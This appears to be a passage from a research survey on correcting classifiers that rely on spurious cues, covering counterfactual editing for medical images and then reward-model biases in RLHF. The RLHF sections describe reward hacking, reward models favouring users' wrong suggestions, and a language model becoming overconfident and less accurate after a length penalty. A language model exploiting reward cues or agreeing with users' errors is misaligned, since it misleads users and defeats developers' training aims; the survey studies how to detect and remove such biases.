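Suppose the network correctly classifies an image of a cow on grass. If it relies on the background, the easiest way to change its prediction to "camel" is to turn the grass into sand. The expert sees that the animal is still a cow, and the image of a cow on sand is added to the training data. The expert only has to recognise cows and doesn't need to suspect that the network relies on the grass. Kaushik and colleagues' editors also needed to know only the core feature, but they had to write each edit themselves, whereas CFKD's expert only judges edits.

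The method came out of work on follicles. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) first examined a follicle detector with heatmaps of the pixels behind its decisions. The heatmaps didn't match the biological criterion, but they didn't reveal what the detector was using either. A generator then edited primordial follicles until a classifier classified them as growing. The edits made the follicles larger, which exposed the reliance on size, something heatmaps cannot easily show even when they highlight the follicle.

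CFKD can also work when a group has no examples, because the generator supplies the missing images. DFR cannot balance the groups in that case, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need at least one class that has examples both with and without the cue.

### Results for the nine datasets

Delzer and Bender's main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. A rule that used only the cue would score 50%. The table gives their results with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

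| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
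| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Hospitals, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Hospitals, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| **Mean of all nine** | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| **Mean of the three medical rows** | 67.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 75.9% |

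CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and its mean is five points above RR-ClArC's. But nearly all of this lead comes from the datasets of squares and faces. On the medical images, the five methods' means are within 3.4 points of each other.

Worst-group accuracy on the medical images gives a different order.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
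| Hospitals, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Hospitals, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

By this measure, CFKD has the lowest mean of the five methods (49.6%) and Group DRO the highest (65.4%). Delzer and Bender did not choose settings to maximise worst-group accuracy, so the order might have been different if they had. Still, the worst group probably matters most for a medical classifier.

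On the asymmetric hospital data, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The rare group in this version consists of cancer images from one of the hospitals. If it is also the worst group, as seems likely, the network missed almost two thirds of those cancers after correction. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated images but could not see what had gone wrong. Some edits changed the cells and others the colour, as they should, and the results looked like plausible tissue. Without a pathologist, they could not tell whether the images were good or the labels were right, so they did not know which settings to change.

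DFR scored low partly because of how it was tested. It works best on images that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and reused the training images. In most cases the network already labelled nearly all of the 32 balanced images correctly, and they started from the old weights instead of fitting the last layer from scratch, so the loss was close to zero and training hardly changed anything. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images per group and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD. DFR may therefore be enough for someone who can find around a hundred images per group.

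### Choosing settings with two validation images

When a rare group has only two validation images, a single image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. This harms P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most because they have many settings to choose, and with so many candidates, some will classify both images correctly by luck.

The layer at which the correction is applied is an important setting. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the projection came right after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the test, while an otherwise identical version with a different estimate of the cue's direction would have scored 81.1%. This 4.5-point difference is larger than most gaps between methods on the medical images.

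CFKD avoids the problem by using a different criterion, the share of edits that the expert accepts as real changes of class. When a network relies on the cue, most edits that change its prediction leave the true class unchanged, so the share is low. The share rises as the network's predictions come to match the expert's judgments. The 2023 experiments with Bender and colleagues' early version of CFKD support this criterion, since the share tracked accuracy on unbiased test images and ordinary validation accuracy did not.

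### Labelling the cue automatically

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the cue labels from the biased network itself, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). This method computes a heatmap for every image by passing the network's output score back layer by layer, so that each pixel gets a share of the score. It then clusters similar heatmaps. A person judges which clusters show the network relying on a cue. Every image in such a cluster gets the same cue label.

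SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. It failed on both versions of CelebA Blond, on the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling and on the symmetric hospital data. In the hospital images, it missed the difference in colour and picked out a black bar that covers part of a few slides. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. These may be real spurious cues, but they were not the ones Delzer and Bender set out to correct.

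Even the usable labels were sometimes poor. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with an opaque watermark, but only 6 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have found the same clusters.

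Across the five datasets, replacing correct cue labels with SpRAy's lowered P-ClArC's mean from 77.6% to 74.3% and RR-ClArC's from 79.1% to 75.8%. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. CFKD, which uses no cue labels, averaged 85.0% on the same five datasets.

An annotator can also use the network to help label the cue. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start from a few images known to contain an artefact, such as a plaster beside a skin lesion. They estimate the artefact's direction in the network's representation space and rank the other images by how far their representations extend along it. The annotator checks the top of the list and corrects the labels, and the program re-estimates the direction. This should save a lot of work when an artefact is rare, but someone has to find the first examples.

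Cue labels would have been easy to get for both medical datasets. Camelyon17 records which hospital each image came from, and a program could probably measure follicle size. CFKD's ability to work without cue labels matters more when no such record exists or nobody has identified the cue.

### A trained model in place of the expert

In their comparison, Delzer and Bender used an "oracle" rather than a pathologist to judge the images. The oracle was a second network trained on a version of the data in which all four groups were equally large. If it gave the original and the edited image the same label, the edit counted as leaving the class unchanged.

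This makes the experiment repeatable, but it also gives CFKD information that no other method received. The oracle learned from data without the bias, and its judgements determined the labels of the new images and the choice of the final network. In practice nobody would have such an oracle. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone who had the unbiased data should train on it.

There is some evidence that people can replace the oracle. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tried several kinds of teacher on Squares. A human teacher clearly improved the network, though somewhat less than the oracle did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network to chance accuracy, so careless judgements do damage. But judging generated tissue is much harder than telling a dark square from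 a bright one, which almost anyone can do.

The closest thing to a medical test is a 2023 study of follicles, in which Bender and colleagues judged the edits themselves in three rounds of 100. Afterwards, the edits that flipped the network's answer changed the granulosa cells instead of the follicle's size, as intended. But the researchers had no unbiased test set, so they could not report accuracy.

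The authors also have a stake in the result, since Bender helped to create CFKD and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper on it. That paper reports the same five CFKD scores for the symmetric datasets and Follicles, so the 2026 comparison does not replicate them independently. Other methods' scores did change between the two papers. DFR's fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on the symmetric hospital data and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles. Shifts this large are a reason not to take the ranking on medical images too seriously.

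CFKD also depends heavily on its image generator. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues replaced their own editing method with three older ones on the hospital data. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than the uncorrected network's 55.3%.

A better starting network needs less correction. Bender and colleagues repeated the hospital experiment with UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, and trained only a linear classifier on its representation. The classifier scored 70.6% without correction, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD, so the two methods differed by less than two points. Most developers would now start from a network of this kind.

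### Computing time and experts' time

P-ClArC needs the least computation of the methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. Finding the direction takes seconds, and retraining the later layers typically took one or two minutes. To find good settings, Delzer and Bender varied the layer (13 options), the class used to estimate the direction (2), the way of computing the direction (2) and the way of summarising the representation (3). Trying all 156 combinations would take about three to five hours, but the search can run unattended.

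RR-ClArC takes longer because each pass through the data takes 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training, and some runs needed over 200 passes. It also has more settings. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes but never more than two hours. CFKD required the most computing by far, since it trains a generator and then produces thousands of images, so Delzer and Bender could not search its settings systematically.

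CFKD also takes the most human judgement. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, an expert would have to make up to 4,000 judgements, or about 5,400 for Follicles. None of the CFKD papers reports how long each judgement takes. At ten seconds each, 4,000 judgements would take eleven hours and 5,400 would take fifteen. Labelling the cue by hand in all 1,000 images would take less than three hours at the same speed, if the labeller knew what to look for and could see it.

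Fewer judgements may be enough. Bender and colleagues made 300 for follicles in 2023, which would take 50 minutes at that speed. They also tried grouping similar edits into clusters, so that the expert could judge many images with one decision. On faces with a brightness cue, this worked about as well as judging the edits one by one.

A hospital may have to correct its classifier again when its equipment or patients change. In *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) held design sessions of about half an hour each with five healthcare experts. All five were keen to help correct biased data, but Bhattacharya and colleagues describe debiasing as a continual process and expect experts' limited availability to be a problem. The sessions were about designing an interface, so they did not measure how long a correction would take.

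### Evidence from skin images and X-rays

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced RR-ClArC and compared it with P-ClArC on photographs of skin lesions and on X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate the children's ages. They planted a cue in some training images of a single class. In the X-rays, the cue was added brightness. In the skin photographs, it was a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels, which people can hardly see. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when every test image contained the cue.

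| Images and network | Ordinary training | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, VGG-16 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Hands, ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| Hands, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% / 44.3% | 65.2% / 35.1% | 77.6% / 70.3% |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
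| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

RR-ClArC improved accuracy on images with the cue in all six cases, but lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 points. P-ClArC did about as well in the first case and ruined the network in the last. Delzer and Bender retrained the network after the projection and Dreyer and colleagues did not, which may be why P-ClArC never did such damage in the 2026 comparison. Dreyer and colleagues designed RR-ClArC themselves, and they had perfect cue labels and far more images. Still, their results support Delzer and Bender's finding that RR-ClArC's penalty usually works better than P-ClArC's projection.

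They also show how much the method of estimating the direction matters. The weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the cue are a common choice, but their cosine similarity with the true direction was below 0.6. An estimate based on the correlation between the representation and the cue labels had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) suggests that the two remedies work well together. It benchmarks rebalancing the training data against several ways of separating the spurious cue from the rest of the representation. Across three datasets, the most consistent results came from combining rebalancing with a penalty on distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear links. In one comparison, this combination improved on the penalty alone by 36%. For most of the other representation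 methods, though, combining them with rebalancing did no better than rebalancing alone.

Generated X-rays can also reveal a bias. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs on data with progressively stronger correlations between the X-ray view and the diagnosis. As the correlation grew, changing only the view in a test image flipped the classifier's answer more often, while random edits had no such effect. CFKD trains its generator on the small biased dataset, but *RoentMod* (2025) combines two existing models, without further training, to add signs of disease to real chest X-rays.

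### When the rare groups are empty

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a harder case. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used breast scans from more than 900 patients and arranged the training data so that every image with a tumour came from a scanner with a field strength of 1.5 tesla and every image without one from a 3-tesla scanner. Two networks scored 99% on validation data with the same arrangement, but 52% and 55% on ordinary test data. When trained on the same number of randomly selected patients, they scored 77% and 81%. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern.

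People cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye, so an expert would not discover this cue. The records include the scanner's field strength, but labels alone would not make DFR, P-ClArC or RR-ClArC usable, because neither class contains images from both scanners. CFKD could in principle still work, since the expert only has to see that the tumour is unchanged, even if the edit is invisible. Won and colleagues did not test any corrections. Because CFKD failed on the hospital slides and the failure is unexplained, it would be safer to collect some tumour scans from the other kind of machine.

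## Biases in reward models that change as a language model is trained

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get higher scores. Whatever the reward model overrates therefore becomes more common in the answers it scores next. This doesn't happen when a classifier relies on differences between hospital scanners, because the scanners don't change in response. A correction for a reward model's biases has to work on answers that change as the language model is trained.

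### How a reward model picks up cues

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. The score usually comes from a linear layer, the reward head, on top of a language model's representation. A reward model is therefore much like the classifiers in earlier sections and can learn the same kinds of shortcut.

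The best-known cue is length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *ODIN* that the longer answer was preferred in 66% of their test pairs, which they attribute largely to human raters' taste for long answers. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 86.8% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 39.3% of the time when it was shorter. Formatting can work in the same way. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mentions bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:".

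Agreement with the user is a subtler cue that an answer is correct, since users are often right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

None of these cues is purely spurious. A longer answer may be more informative, just as the words "What color" give a model useful information about a question. This makes it harder to decide what a correction should remove.

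### Why the bias moves

Developers usually train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Training can amplify a modest preference in the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for bullet points, and the language model uses them in 20% of its answers. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of bullet points by e², or about 7.4, and their share rises to 65%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 93%.

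Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that, as a language model is trained, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Its scores for these answers may be unreliable in ways that no test on the original data would reveal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues add that the relationship between score and length keeps changing during training, so a length penalty that fits at the start may not fit later.

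Researchers call the result reward hacking or overoptimisation. To observe it, they often use a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *InfoRM* and saw the ordinary reward model's scores keep rising while the gold scores fell.

### RRM: answers to other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes the data without editing any text. It works as follows:

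1. For each prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, draw two other examples at random. This gives two answers that belong to the prompt and four that don't.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each of the four others, and mark its own answer as better. This gives eight pairs.
3. Pair the four other answers with one another, and mark each of these six pairs as a tie.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.
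5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones kept.

Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones have bullet points, independently of each other. When only one answer in an original pair has bullet points, that answer wins 69% of the time. In the eight pairs from step 2, bullet points are equally common among winners and losers. Adding these pairs to the original one lowers that 69% to 52%, and the ties further weaken the link between bullet points and winning.

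Like D-VQA's mismatched questions and pictures, RRM relies only on the assumption that a good answer depends on the prompt, so nobody has to specify cues such as length or bullet points. But this assumption also limits which cues RRM can remove. Agreement with the user depends on the prompt too, and an answer to another prompt can hardly agree with this user. RRM would probably not weaken that cue, and might even strengthen it.

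Liu and colleagues expanded their training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on the reasoning questions. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model, a procedure called best-of-N selection. The ordinary reward model picked answers that averaged 2,992 characters, while RRM picked answers that averaged 1,770. After a statistical adjustment for length, the share of picked answers that beat GPT-4's was 40.5% for the ordinary model and 62.8% for RRM.

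### Crome: machine-written better and worse answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which does edit the answers. Like the machine-written counterfactuals for film reviews, its edits change the core features without specifically targeting the spurious cues. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a good answer to be worse in one respect, or a weak answer to be better in one respect, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

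An edit can change a cue by accident. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, for example, and the reward model could then learn to reward length after all. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The training loss for a tie is

−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. The reward model thus learns that greater length earns nothing when neither answer addresses the question.

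Crome needs no list of spurious features, but its results depend on a language model correctly listing the core ones. With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. When the model scored each answer separately, the lead shrank to two points. Crome kept a smaller advantage when a weaker open model replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor.

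Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test the effect on a language model's answers. When each reward model selected from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. This is a less demanding test than training, because the language model never changes and so cannot learn to produce what the reward model overrates.

### ODIN: one score for length and one for quality

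ODIN, the method of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, leaves the data alone. It requires someone to name the cue, in this case length, but a program can measure length, so nobody has to label examples. The reward model gets two linear heads on the same representation, and the sum of their scores has to predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss,

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length),

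pushes everything related to length into one head and out of the other. A further penalty keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. Developers then throw the length head away and train the language model on the quality score alone.

The quality score had almost no correlation with length (−0.03), and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the reward model was still right 82.4% of the time when the preferred answer was longer and only 45.4% when it was shorter. Some of this gap may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. Another likely reason is that ODIN measures the correlation across a batch of different prompts, which can hide a link between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

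Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with many settings and compared the results at equal answer length. ODIN gave better answers than an ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4, at all average lengths above 210 tokens. It also did better than subtracting a fixed penalty for each token, perhaps partly because the bias is not linear in length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a small model that learned a nonlinear relationship between score and length. In a study with eight students as raters, ODIN's answers also won at all three lengths tested.

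Liu and colleagues directly compared RRM, which augments the training data, with ODIN, which debiases the reward model's representation. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter language model on answers ranked by each reward model. One of ODIN's designers also co-wrote the RRM paper, so the comparison is probably fair to ODIN.

| Reward model used in training | Wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length | Wins, unadjusted | Answer length (characters) | MT-Bench score |
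|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

Both remedies shortened the answers and improved them. RRM won more often against GPT-4, while ODIN did slightly better on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. RRM also covers cues other than length. The ties made little difference, so most of RRM's benefit came from the pairs in which an answer to another prompt loses.

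### InfoRM: compressing the representation

InfoRM does not target a specific cue. It scores each answer from a compressed vector, using the same kind of bottleneck as VIBERT, the method for sentence pairs, so it should share VIBERT's weakness against a single strong cue. For example, the bottleneck will probably keep length, because length helps predict people's choices and takes very little information to store.

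In a simulation, Miao and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the preference data. Training against the ordinary reward model soon lowered the gold score, whereas training against InfoRM kept raising both the gold score and InfoRM's own score. They then used InfoRM and real human preferences to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers in 54.5% of comparisons with a model trained against an ordinary reward model, and the other model's answers in 12.0%. When the other model's training also included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

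They also found that answers GPT-4 identified as reward-hacked usually lay far from the starting model's answers in the compressed space. Developers can use this distance as a warning sign even if they don't know which cue the language model has begun to exploit.

The successor to InfoRM turns the warning sign into a penalty. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

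√((*s* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*s* − μ)),

from each answer's score. Here *s* is the answer's compressed vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. The formula measures distance relative to the usual spread. In one dimension, an answer two units from the mean has a distance of 4 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 if it is 2.

The newer experiments, on four language models, show that compression alone is not always enough. With Qwen2.5-7B on a set of safety prompts, InfoRM won 31.5% of comparisons with an ordinary reward model that had the drift penalty, and lost 35.5%. With the distance penalty added, it won 35.5% and lost 20.6%. The distance penalty is based on the assumption that good answers resemble the starting model's in the compressed space, so it could also penalize answers that are unusual but better.

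### Removing directions from a finished reward model

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly corrected reward models without retraining them. Fein and colleagues do this with projection. To find the direction for length, they have a language model pad correct answers to mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480. The direction is the difference between the average representations of the long and short versions. Because both versions are correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness, just as comparing cows on grass with cows on sand isolates the background.

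An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, scored padded answers too high. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected it. A fixed length penalty would make these newer models worse. Projection reduced both biases because it removes the length direction, whether the reward head uses it to raise or lower the score.

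Projection also reduced the reward models' bias against hedging. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the length direction barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection, the correction improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five reward models.

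Projection could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. The correct strength of projection also varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence to make the reward models favour confident wording only when an answer was correct. For one reward model, the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing half of each direction did no harm.

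*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward head instead of the representation. For a linear head with weights *w*, the two are equivalent when they remove the same direction *v*, since

*w* · (*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*) = (*w* − (*w*·*v*)*v*) · *h*.

HARVE estimates several directions from pairs of good and reward-hacked answers and removes them all at once. Its test set has 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking. Across eight reward models, this edit improved robustness more than fine-tuning did, which is some evidence that changing how a representation is used can compete with retraining on examples.

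Correcting for style may require a more precise method than projection. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, as SHIFT did for biographies, and switches off features that respond to presentation. On hard cases where style and substance conflict, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. All three methods require someone to name a cue or a type of hacking and provide contrasting examples, though a language model can write many of those examples.

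Other recent methods build the separation into training. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) splits the representation into a spurious part and a bias-free part. A reward model that used only the bias-free part had much higher worst-case accuracy than one that used both. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) penalises information about a named attribute such as length. A penalty weight of 1 worked well, but a weight of 0.1 left most of the bias in place and a weight of 10 badly reduced accuracy. Developers using such a method therefore still need a reliable way to tell when they have corrected enough.

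### When one cue replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a strong reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
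|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, but the language model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those questions and response length would have judged the penalty a success. Agreement with the user did not change significantly.

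Lamparth and colleagues attribute the harm to pressure shifting from length to confidence. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models score hedged answers too low. But leaving out a hedge also shortens an answer, so the length penalty may have raised confidence by itself. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

An invented example shows how the shift can happen. Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, and β is 1. In the starting model's answers, length and confidence each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging makes answers longer. If the two are normally distributed, ideal training changes their averages by the covariance matrix times the reward weights, so each rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the reward for length, average length instead falls 0.5 below the starting model's,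 and average confidence rises 1 above it, because training no longer favors the longer answers that tend to be hedged.

If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting model, confidence would rise by one unit both before and after the correction. Developers cannot tell which outcome will occur from a test on a fixed collection of answers, because the test does not involve the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that reward models with identical results on fixed test data can produce a real improvement, a shift to another cue or an overcorrection, depending on the language model being trained. This holds even if the true quality of every test answer is known.

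They also retested a published correction that fits a curve to score against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured longer or shorter answers. On mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Fein and colleagues' projection did better in the same kind of test, though the two papers share their lead authors.

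So removing one cue can lead a language model to exploit another, but the clearest evidence concerns a simple length penalty. Whether RRM, Crome or InfoRM has the same effect is hard to say. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough about other cues to rule it out. They recommend training or selecting answers with at least two starting models, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user each time. ("Biases that change between tasks and over time" describes a similar substitution in image classifiers.)

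### Following the bias over several rounds

Developers can collect new preferences on a language model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again, so they don't have to predict what the language model will exploit. Wolf and colleagues simulated four such rounds, using a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed when training took the language model far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setting they tried.

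The two choices that mattered most were training the reward model on preferences from all rounds, which worked better than using only the newest, and restarting the language model from its original state instead of continuing from the last round. A language model that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover when the next round continued training it.

Developers can also search for the reward model's current weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) finds answers that the reward model scores wrongly and adds them to its training data. Language models trained against the retrained reward model also improved. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of what drives a reward model's choices and filters out those that concern real quality. It writes each remaining cue into rejected answers, for example by adding a flourish without improving the content,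 and fine-tunes the reward model to keep scoring the better answers higher. Developers therefore don't need to name the cue before augmenting the data, and they get a list of cues that a person can check.

Repeating the process does not remove a bias that the raters have. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the labels cannot be biased because they come from the gold model, which defines what counts as a good answer. Human raters who like long answers will go on rewarding length in every round, and the reward model will learn this bias more thoroughly from more of their preferences. A correction such as ODIN or RRM could be applied in each round, but Wolf and colleagues used ordinary reward models throughout, and how well a debiased one would perform over several rounds is still an open question.

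## Biases that change between tasks and over time

A reward model's bias shifts because the language model adapts to it. Other models' biases can change for reasons unrelated to their answers, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a photo agency starts adding watermarks, or developers train a classifier on a new task. Patil and colleagues argue that a fixed set of edits stops being useful when biases change, but this is true only of some changes. The same holds for a fixed correction to the representation.

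### Four kinds of change

Suppose someone has corrected a classifier so that it no longer uses grass and sand to tell cows from camels. In later photographs, the bias can change in four ways:

1. The correlation gets stronger or weaker. Cows stand on grass in 99% or 60% of the photographs instead of 90%.
2. The correlation reverses. Most cows now stand on sand.
3. The same cue looks different. A drought has turned the grass yellow.
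4. A new cue appears. Most cow photographs now carry a watermark.

If a model truly ignores the background, it is not harmed when the correlation between background and label strengthens, weakens or reverses. It needs further debiasing only when a cue changes in appearance or a new cue emerges.

However, many corrected models still use the cue in some way. Teney and colleagues' penalised model for visual question answering tended to avoid common answers, so it did worse when the original answer frequencies returned. LEACE also uses the cue, though less obviously. When fitted to the hundred photographs, it replaces each pair with shape − 0.4 × background, which makes the averages for grass and sand equal as long as 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. If cows and camels become equally common on both backgrounds, the average is −0.8 for grass and 0.8 for sand, and a linear classifier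 can recover the background again.

### Adjusting to new frequencies

Ignoring a cue is safe, but using it correctly can be better. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, point out that a cue is useful when the picture itself is ambiguous, provided the model knows how common each group currently is. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label and the cue together, and calibrate it so that its probabilities match observed frequencies.
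2. Collect unlabelled examples from the new setting and estimate how common each group is there.
3. Multiply the predicted probability of each group by its new frequency, divide by its old frequency, and rescale.

Suppose a photograph shows only a blurred outline on grass. The classifier gives "cow on grass" a probability of 0.9 and "camel on grass" 0.1, only because their frequencies in training were 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing by those frequencies gives 2 for both, so the outline is not evidence for one animal over the other. If the correlation has reversed and the new frequencies are 0.05 and 0.45, multiplying by them gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the answer changes to "camel".

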